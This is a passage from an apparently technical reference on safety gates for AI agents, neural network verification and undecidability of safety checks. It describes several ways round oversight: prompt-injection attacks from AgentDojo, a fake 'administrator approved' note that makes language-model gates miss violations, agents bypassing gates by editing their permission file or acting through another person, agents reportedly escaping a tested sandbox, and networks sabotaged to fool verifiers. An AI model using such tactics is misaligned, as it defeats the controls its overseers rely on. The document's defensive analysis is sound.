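Language models can help write the policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Cedar is simple enough to analyse automatically, so a deterministic program can check the draft for errors and contradictions. Another model judges whether the draft's meaning is right. *AutoCedar* (2026) adds a plan that is reviewed before drafting, and a verifier then compares each draft with the plan. Its policies matched independently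 written ones in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. In the runs that finished, every mismatch came from the plan. A verifier can't detect a plan that misstates what people want, as the section on translation explains.

Besides the call itself, the policy engine in *AgentCap* (2026) checks that the agent is sufficiently trusted, that the session has met any prerequisites, and that the call doesn't complete a forbidden combination. It also checks where the arguments came from. If the user names the recipient of a payment, the payment may go ahead, but if the name appears only in a document the agent has read, the engine refuses. A gate can check an argument's origin, but it can't determine from a single run whether a document influenced the agent's decision, because that depends on what the agent would have done without the document. When the engine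 approves a call, it issues a token, which a separate gateway verifies before forwarding the call to the tool.

Other gates rely on a language model for part of the decision. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the function that applies a policy, but a model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks every tool that changes data until a model judges that the policy's prerequisites are met. Both gates provide at best a certificate that is conditional on the model's output being correct.

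Each gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) is a fixed test that uses no model. It checks the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, for example to see whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so that faults in the gate don't block legitimate work. That may be reasonable for customer service, but anyone who can make the gate crash can get past it. Where a violation would be serious, a gate that crashes should block the call.

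### Safety, task success and overhead

Ray measured what happens when the gate is a language model. He used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. The agent was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and he tried two other small models as gates over 949 episodes each:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
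|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller gate prevented most attacks, largely because it blocked most calls. The larger one let the agent work almost as well as before, but the drop in attacks was too small to be statistically significant. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so these results may not generalize to stronger agents.

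Ray also compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the larger gate, 29 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but 22 that had failed without it succeeded. He attributes these 22 successes to feedback, since a refusal changes what the agent tries next. Developers therefore can't use records of an agent running without a gate to predict how well the gate will work.

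Text in a request can also sway a language-model gate. In a separate test, Ray added a short note to each request claiming that an administrator had already approved it. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 models. The note would not affect a spending limit that depends only on the amount, the recipient and the date.

The time a gate takes depends on what it checks and how often. Schneider points out that monitoring every machine instruction could add a lot of overhead, whereas checking file access adds little because the operating system already takes control at each access. Tool calls are much rarer than machine instructions or file accesses, and comparing a payment with a running total takes far less time than a language model needs to write the call. A gate that is a language model needs another model run for every action it checks.

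### When doing nothing is dangerous

Ray's theory assumes that a blocked action has no effect and that blocking is therefore always safe. This holds for deleting files but not for driving a car. *Shielding*, a method from reinforcement learning, deals with such cases by using a model of the environment to calculate which actions are still safe.

Suppose a vehicle can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and then moves forward at the new speed. It is 5 metres from a barrier and travelling at 3 metres per second:

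| Action | New speed | Distance left | Can it still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Keep the same speed | 3 | 2 | No |
| Accelerate | 4 | 1 | No |

None of these actions causes an immediate collision, so a gate that blocked only immediate collisions would permit them all. But if the vehicle keeps the same speed now, full braking afterwards still takes it 2 metres in the next second and 1 metre in the one after, and it hits the barrier. A vehicle with speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop. The shield permits an action only if at least that much distance remains afterwards, so here it permits only braking.

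For a finite model, a computer can find the permitted actions without a formula. It starts with every state in which no collision has happened, then removes each state from which every action leads to a collision or to a state it has already removed. It repeats the removal step until no such states are left. The shield then permits only actions that lead to the remaining states. If the vehicle starts in one of these states, it always has a permitted action and never collides.

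Ray traces shields to work by Bloem and colleagues in 2015 and Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018. Later versions allow for chance in the environment. All of them depend on their model of the environment. For example, a wet road that doubles the stopping distance would invalidate the calculation above. Shields also need an environment simple enough to model, which an agent with a web browser and an email account does not have.

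### Every route must pass through the gate

A gate can guarantee nothing about actions that bypass it, so every relevant action must pass through it. Security engineers call this requirement *complete mediation*. Schneider's rule about messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, and he warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. In the case of the Cursor user who lost a Documents folder, the product's protection covered its file-editing tools but not deletion commands in the terminal.

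A gate on terminal commands doesn't fully solve this. If it searches each command for the name of the usual deletion program, it will miss a Python script that deletes files by another method. The gate can instead be placed in the operating system, which all these methods have to go through. But the operating system can't easily tell a payment to the landlord from any other encrypted web traffic, so the spending limit needs its own gate at the bank. Schneider showed that several such gates used together enforce all of their policies at once.

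The agent must also be unable to alter the gate. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace both conditions to the 1972 idea of a *reference monitor*. A coding agent that can edit the file containing its own permissions fails the second condition. An agent could also get around the gate through another person. For example, an assistant allowed to send email could ask a colleague to delete the files on the colleague's computer, where a gate on the assistant's file deletions would not apply.

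Engineers can't easily be sure they have found every route. In July 2026, according to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's agents left an isolated environment that the company had tested. Engineers can start from an environment with no outside connections and add only those that have a gate, instead of searching for routes to close. They then have to establish that the isolation holds, the kind of property people have proved for seL4.

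## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A gate limits what a model can do without examining the model. One can also try to prove something about the model directly. Once training has finished, the learned numbers in a neural network, called *parameters*, no longer change. A typical specification names a region D of inputs and a set P of outputs, and requires that

f(x) ∈ P for every x ∈ D.

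The standard case is *local robustness*. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a stop sign. Local robustness requires it to give the same label to every image whose pixel values all differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount ε. The network computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so a verifier has to prove that "stop sign" scores highest for every such image. The proof doesn't cover a second photograph of the same sign or establish that the original label was right.

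Other specifications have a physical meaning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft and computes a score for each of five advisories. A specification might rule out one advisory whenever the other aircraft is within a certain range of distances and speeds.

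### A proof by hand

Many networks consist largely of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. It is *active* if its input is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The claim to prove is that y ≤ 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method computes an interval for each part of the formula. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because the method allows for both units to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

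Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem:

- If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is at most 1. So y ≤ 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. So y ≤ 1.

A verifier can also avoid the split by tracking how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above the line (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Such linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but they can also be too loose. For the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, the best upper bound they give is ½, so the verifier still has to split the region.

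### Branch and bound

For a larger network, a verifier starts from the input region, computes bounds on the first layer's outputs, uses those to bound the second layer, and so on. This is called *bound propagation*. If the final bounds are too loose to prove the specification, most of the leading verifiers continue with *branch and bound*:

1. Choose an *unstable* unit, which is one that may be active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others.
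2. Split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
3. Propagate bounds again in each case. Drop every case in which they prove the specification, and split the remaining ones further.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the specification. In a case where the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine exactly whether that case contains a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks if the computer does exact arithmetic.

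Splitting the problem into cases may take a very long time, because n unstable units can require 2ⁿ cases. The network above has two unstable units but needs only two cases, since the units are never active together. But if n units each receive a separate input between −1 and 1, every combination of active and inactive units occurs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and if all were unstable and independent, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Real problems are usually much easier, because many units are stable in a small region and a good bound can settle a large group of cases at once.

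### Why the worst case is hard

The difficulty extends beyond branch and bound. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in the region leads to a forbidden output is *NP-complete*. This means that whenever the answer is yes, there is a short certificate that a program can check quickly, but a fast algorithm for finding the answer would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

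Katz and colleagues announced this result in the *Reluplex* paper. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the proof. The original proof used an input that violates the property as the certificate, without showing that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are active, so a checker only has to solve a linear problem.

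To show that the question is hard, they translate a well-known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. 3SAT asks whether one can make each of several variables true or false so that a list of clauses all hold. An example of a clause is "A or B or not C". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It can compute "not C" as 1 − C, and the whole clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)),

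which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold.

However, a network also accepts fractions. With A = B = ½ and C = 1, the clause above comes out as 1 although nothing in it is true. The network therefore needs a second output for each variable x,

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½,

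which is the network from the worked example, shifted. It equals 0 only if x is 0 or 1, so the specification can exclude fractions by requiring it to be 0. The corresponding part of the original proof didn't work, because it let through every value between 0 and 1. After the repair, a fast verifier for ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3SAT.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their expanded paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that a short certificate also exists for networks with other piecewise linear units.

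These certificates prove violations. If a network is robust, the finished tree of cases can certify this, but it may have 2ⁿ branches. Most complexity theorists believe that some true robustness claims have no short certificate of any kind.

### What verifiers can prove in practice

Developers of verifiers hold a competition every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

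The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds from straight lines with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
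| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 100% |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
| Large images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% |

The ACAS Xu problems show how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first tried these problems, some runs took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit.

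The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change. For the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any network robust. The shares of problems solved aren't success rates on ordinary images, because the people who proposed the vision transformer and 100-class problems had removed the ones a basic method could prove.

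Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in each colour value, labelled 84 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that it was both right and robust on 66 per cent of the set. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

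### When verifiers disagree

If one tool reports a proof and another produces a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the specification, the reported proof was wrong. Ladner and colleagues used this and similar checks to count 955 incorrect results from Agate, an early prototype; 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth; and one from α,β-CROWN. The counts include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so not all the incorrect results were false proofs.

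A false proof can escape notice if no tool finds a counterexample. In one competition, a verifier called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may be unsound on them. The results don't show which, because the problem set leaves out most cases with known counterexamples. ACT had ten incorrect results on other problems. Another problem set in the competition tests for unsoundness by using networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find.

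The tools do not have to supply a certificate with a proof, although the organisers hope to require one eventually. Until then, the trusted base for a claim of robustness includes the entire verifier. This matters more now that AI systems write verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to produce the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems and had no incorrect results. With no kernel to check its proofs, people have to trust the code or compare its answers with those of other tools.

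### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply exponentials. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. Both models label about 60 per cent of images correctly.

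Researchers have proved bounds for parts of real language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the substitute networks that researchers use to interpret a model's layers. People can label a substitute's units with concepts, but the substitute is useful only if it behaves like the layer it stands for. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. For each word in a sentence, Ladner and Althoff took the region between the embeddings of its synonyms, then used a verifier to bound how far the substitute could differ from the original layer. They obtained bounds for every layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but in the later layers the gap was too large for the interpretations to be meaningful.

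Each of these results applies to a single layer. The verifiers can't yet propagate a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a new region at each layer from sample sentences. They propose to join the layers by proving that the outputs of each block always fall inside the region assumed for the next, which would work like an invariant. The regions are still too small to contain those outputs, by a factor of five in one example.

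Some robustness claims about these models are false, so even a better verifier couldn't prove them. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) 21 per cent of the time.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the behaviour of attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, near five sample inputs. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 1,400 times as many parameters, and a frontier model also writes thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a frontier model's complete answers. Whether an algorithm could do so in principle depends on assumptions about precision and length, which a later section covers.

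### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each step and the order of the steps can change the result. In single precision, a common format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Therefore

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

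Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's results. They developed an efficient way to find inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier reported as proved, and used it to show that two verifiers were unsound.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can fully account for its own rounding errors, prove a true theorem about a network in exact real-number arithmetic, and still be wrong about the network as deployed. To demonstrate this, they altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on how the computer did the arithmetic. One altered version was right 98.11 per cent of the time at one level of precision and 0.11 per cent at another.

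In two of the four tests, none of the ten configurations of well-known verifiers detected the hidden behaviour. In one, the behaviour depended on precision, and ordinary computers triggered it. In the other, it depended on a rare order of addition that did not occur in any of the eight environments tested. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the results don't show how often a network nobody has tampered with fails in this way. But a proof about the network in real-number arithmetic is not enough if the network's supplier might be malicious.

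Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the deployment environment and having the verifier use exactly the same precision, rounding and order of operations. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound. The competition has faced the same problem. Until 2025 it accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be scored as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the specification exactly when run in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible, but that it still depends on the software.

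### Robustness with a stated probability

*Randomised smoothing* gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks too large for a verifier. The user adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how robust the new classifier is. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the label "cat" to noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Then the smoothed classifier's label remains "cat" for every image within a distance

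R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's structure, because it depends only on how much the noise distributions around two nearby images overlap.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the user has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose "cat" is the most common label in a first sample, and the network then labels all of 1,000 new noisy copies "cat". If p were below 0.993, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 1,000. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the radius is about 0.62. This certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, although the theorem behind it is certain. Someone who issued 10,000 such certificates should expect up to ten to be wrong.

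A radius of 0.62 also allows only a small change to each value if the change is spread evenly over the image. Each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can change by about 2.8/255, and each of the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 image by about 0.4/255. The user must run the network at least a thousand times for each certificate.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Another way to weaken the guarantee is to prove how often a network is right rather than what it does on each input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Running such a model on every possible list always proves its accuracy, but there are already about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

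An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then check how much more attention the larger number in each pair receives and, separately, how reliably the model copies each number. From these results it calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all lists. There are only 4,096 pairs, so this takes far less work than running every list. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the bound is lower but still true, so the method is sound even if an untrusted AI system supplies the explanation.

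Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge explanations of neural networks, and lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. Learned parameters contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. They may nearly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst about each one, and these worst cases add up. The models had a single attention layer and lacked other components that every large language model has. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be proofs.

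A bound on accuracy is also a poor safety guarantee. A proof that a model is right on 99.9 per cent of inputs does not identify the other 0.1 per cent, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

### Why "the text is harmless" is not yet a specification

Proving that a chatbot's replies are harmless would require definitions of the region of inputs and the set of acceptable outputs, and neither definition is available yet.

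A small change in an image's pixel values usually leaves its meaning alone, so the region to verify is easy to define. Text has no such simple rule, so the competition's sentence classification problems build the region from variants of a sentence. In one of the two groups, a classifier has to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The designers produced variants of each sentence by changing letters or words or by rephrasing it, converted each variant into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them all. The classifier must give the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes across both groups and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may be a point that matches no sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

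The region could be all texts up to some length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its structure, may have to try every text in the region. Practical verification therefore needs a compact description of the region, such as a set of grammatical rules, and a method that checks the whole region at once.

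The set of acceptable outputs is harder to define. Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it. The same command to delete a directory can be useful if the directory holds an old cache and disastrous if it holds the only copy of someone's thesis. A developer could use a second network to score replies for harmfulness and try to prove that the score always stays below a threshold. That is a formal specification, but the resulting certificate would be conditional on the scores being accurate.

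Some requirements on text are easy to state exactly, such as never writing out a certain password in full. But a filter on finished replies can enforce a rule like that without any proof about the network.

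## Safety questions that no algorithm can answer for every program

A complete verifier for ReLU networks always finishes in principle, though it may take too long to be practical. But for programs that can loop indefinitely and store any amount of data, no algorithm can answer even a simple safety question correctly in every case, however long it runs.

### From halting to safety

The proof starts with the *halting problem*, which is to find out whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no algorithm solves it for every program. Suppose one did. Call it H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always finishes and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program and does the following:

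1. Use H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H reports that it halts, loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose an algorithm H could decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. We could then write a program G that reads a program's text, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it halts, and it halts if H reports that it doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

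To get from halting to safety, take any computation M and write this program for the cleaning assistant's computer:

```
simulate M until it halts
delete thesis.doc
```

The thesis is outside the directory, so deleting it breaks the rule. The simulation can't access the disk. If M halts, the program goes on to delete the thesis. If M never halts, the program never reaches its second line and deletes nothing. The program is therefore safe exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that decided safety for every program would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

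Pérez-Acle credits this construction to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence. According to Kang and Kim, it requires that at least one unsafe program exist, and that running a simulation first neither break the rule nor prevent the violation that follows. If the computer stops every program after an hour, the second condition fails, because M may use up the hour before the violation occurs. The next section covers such limits.

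### Rice's theorem

The same argument applies to many questions besides whether a program deletes files. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any property of what programs compute, unless every program has the property or none does.

The proof starts with a program that never answers anything. We can assume it lacks the property, because if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. Some other program, Q, has the property. For any program M, we can write a new program that simulates M, discards the result, and then behaves like Q. If M halts, the new program computes the same thing as Q, so it has the property. If M never halts, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore again solve the halting problem.

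This argument works only if any two programs that compute the same thing either both have the property or both lack it. This is true for properties of a program's behaviour but not for properties of its text, since the new program is longer than Q even when it computes the same answers. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can decide by counting them.

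A condition on a program's text can still guarantee something about its behaviour. If the text contains no deletion command, and the language provides no other way to delete, the program deletes nothing. The condition is easy to check, but some safe programs fail it, such as one whose only deletion command comes after an endless loop.

Strictly, Rice's theorem applies to the answers a program computes, not to actions it takes along the way, such as deleting a file. Kang and Kim therefore rely on the direct construction with M for their safety result.

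### Which requirements evidence can confirm

As the first section explained, a procedure can confirm that any unsafe program is unsafe, but no procedure can confirm that every safe program is safe. If one could, it would confirm that the thesis program is safe for every M that never halts. Running that procedure alongside M would then determine whether any given M halts, which no algorithm can do.

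Pérez-Acle compares this with two other requirements, confidentiality and response. He defines confidentiality as publishing the same sequence of values regardless of the value of a secret bit. Response requires that every request eventually gets an answer.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete an outside file | Yes | No |
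| Publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Each new "No" comes from a program built around an arbitrary M:

- One program simulates M and then publishes the secret. It keeps the secret exactly when M never halts, so compliance is not confirmable.
- Another publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1 it first simulates M and then publishes 0. If M halts, the published values are the same. If M never halts, one run publishes a value and the other publishes nothing, which is a leak. Leaks are therefore not confirmable either.
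- A third simulates M before it answers any request. It fails to respond exactly when M never halts.
- On request number n, the last one simulates M for n steps. If M has halted by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request exactly when M never halts.

The result for confidentiality depends on how confidentiality is defined. In Pérez-Acle's definition, the observer ignores timing and can't tell a program that has stopped from one that is still running.

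He also found a general test for requirements about visible behaviour. The test uses finite records, each showing what a program did, in order, on a few inputs. A requirement is confirmable exactly when some program can generate a list of these records such that any given program meets the requirement if and only if its behaviour begins with a record on the list.

A requirement can fail this test in two ways. A program that has complied so far may still break the requirement later, for example by deleting the thesis at its next step. Or compliance may require more behaviour than any finite record can hold, as with a requirement to answer every request.

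Compliance with "on the first request, make a backup before deleting anything" is confirmable, because once a record shows the backup with no deletion before it, nothing the program does later can change that. But a program that does nothing satisfies "never delete anything without a backup", so compliance with that requirement is not confirmable, since a program that has been idle so far may be about to act. More generally, Pérez-Acle proved that compliance is not confirmable if doing nothing satisfies a requirement and some program violates it. "Never do harm" seems to be a requirement of this kind, since people usually want a program that does nothing to count as harmless.

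Pérez-Acle advises rule-makers to require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Compliance with such a rule is easier to prove, but a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

The computation M can be a familiar one. Goldbach's conjecture, from the eighteenth century, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle's example is a short program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden act if it reaches a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any feasible test. He ran it for a million steps, and it never performed the forbidden act. He also ran a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below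 one million, which failed the test at step 1,001.

The theory allows someone to certify the Goldbach program by proving the conjecture. Mathematicians can also restate the Riemann Hypothesis so that a program could detect any counterexample. Until November 2026, nobody could certify a program that searches for a counterexample and deletes a file if it finds one. If Alpöge's proof is right, that program is safe, and the Lean library contains most of the certificate.

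### A program that acts only if it is certified safe

For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker can never certify. The program contains the checker and, by a standard technique, can refer to its own code:

```
try every possible certificate that this program is safe
if the checker accepts one, delete thesis.doc
```

Suppose a program searches through every possible certificate of its own safety and deletes a user's thesis if a checker accepts one. Any certificate the checker accepted would be false, because the program would then delete the thesis. A sound checker accepts no false certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe, but the checker cannot certify that it is.

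The safe programs that a checker fails to confirm don't have to be long. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers, whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker. A checker also misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the checker as a list, and it would then confirm every safe program, which no algorithm can do.

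The argument two paragraphs above is itself a proof that the program is safe. It relies on the checker being sound, which the checker can't generally prove about itself. A later section explains why, for reasons related to Gödel's theorem. A second checker that takes the first one's soundness as an axiom could certify the program, but it would miss another program.

### Σ1, Π1 and a better search

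Logicians call a statement *Σ1* if it says that at least one object passes some mechanical check, and *Π1* if it says that every object does. "This program deletes an outside file" is Σ1, because it says that the deletion has happened after some number of steps. "This program never deletes an outside file" is Π1. A question is confirmable exactly when a yes to it is a Σ1 statement.

Confidentiality and response are one level higher, at Π2, because they combine the two forms. For response, every request must have some number of steps after which the program has answered it. Pérez-Acle shows that an imaginary device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would decide safety, but not confidentiality or response.

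"This theorem has a proof" is also a Σ1 statement, so a language model that searches for Lean proofs runs the same propose-and-check loop as one that searches for ways to break into a computer. Kang and Kim proved that no model, however good, can get around the limits described in this section.

Suppose a model proposes inputs that might make a program delete an outside file, and a checker runs the program on each one for a set number of steps. After a fixed number of attempts, the search reports either a violation or "nothing found". Every violation it reports is real, but it also reports "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If there were only finitely many such programs, someone could list them in a table. An algorithm that checked the table and then ran the search would decide safety for every program, which is impossible.

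The proof assumes only that the model and the stopping rule are computable procedures that always produce a result, so it applies both to a model trained on every known exploit and to a program that tries inputs in alphabetical order. A better model finds more violations with the same number of attempts but still misses infinitely many unsafe programs. Random choices don't help either, according to Pérez-Acle, because a randomised method that was right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be converted into an ordinary algorithm that was always right.

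Kang and Kim point out that the two kinds of search have very different consequences when they fail. A mathematician who finds no proof has lost only the time and effort spent searching, but a company that finds no way out of its sandbox may go on to rely on the sandbox even though a way out may exist.

The unsafe programs that a checker misses can be infinite in number and still be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He left out programs whose safety he couldn't settle, which may make the tests look a little better than they are. He concludes that the difficulty comes mostly from programs written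 to defeat the checker. For ordinary software, then, a clean result from a stronger search is better evidence of safety than one from a weaker search, but it is much weaker evidence when the code's author knows how the search works.

A better model also helps the defender search for a proof that a program is safe, which a checker can then confirm. The defender can search for violations at the same time, and success in either search settles whether the program is safe, but for some safe programs neither search will ever succeed.

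### "No procedure for all programs" and "no proof for this program"

The results so far show that no single procedure correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. As Kang and Kim stress, a particular program may still have a proof, and the directory cleaner at the start of this reference had a short one. Several papers go further and argue that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe, but these results do not support that claim.

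Whether a single program is safe is always decidable in a trivial sense. Either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer for that program. The question is decidable even if nobody knows which algorithm is right, because decidability only requires that a correct one exist.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The first of two arguments is that a sound and complete verifier can't be fast, because checking ReLU networks is NP-complete and Rice's theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation. This is largely right, if one assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms. Agarwal accepts that language models with a fixed context window and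 finite precision fall outside the part that relies on Rice's theorem. But Agarwal goes too far in applying the claim about networks to every non-trivial property. For example, a single run can determine whether a network's output is positive when all its inputs are 0, which is a non-trivial property.

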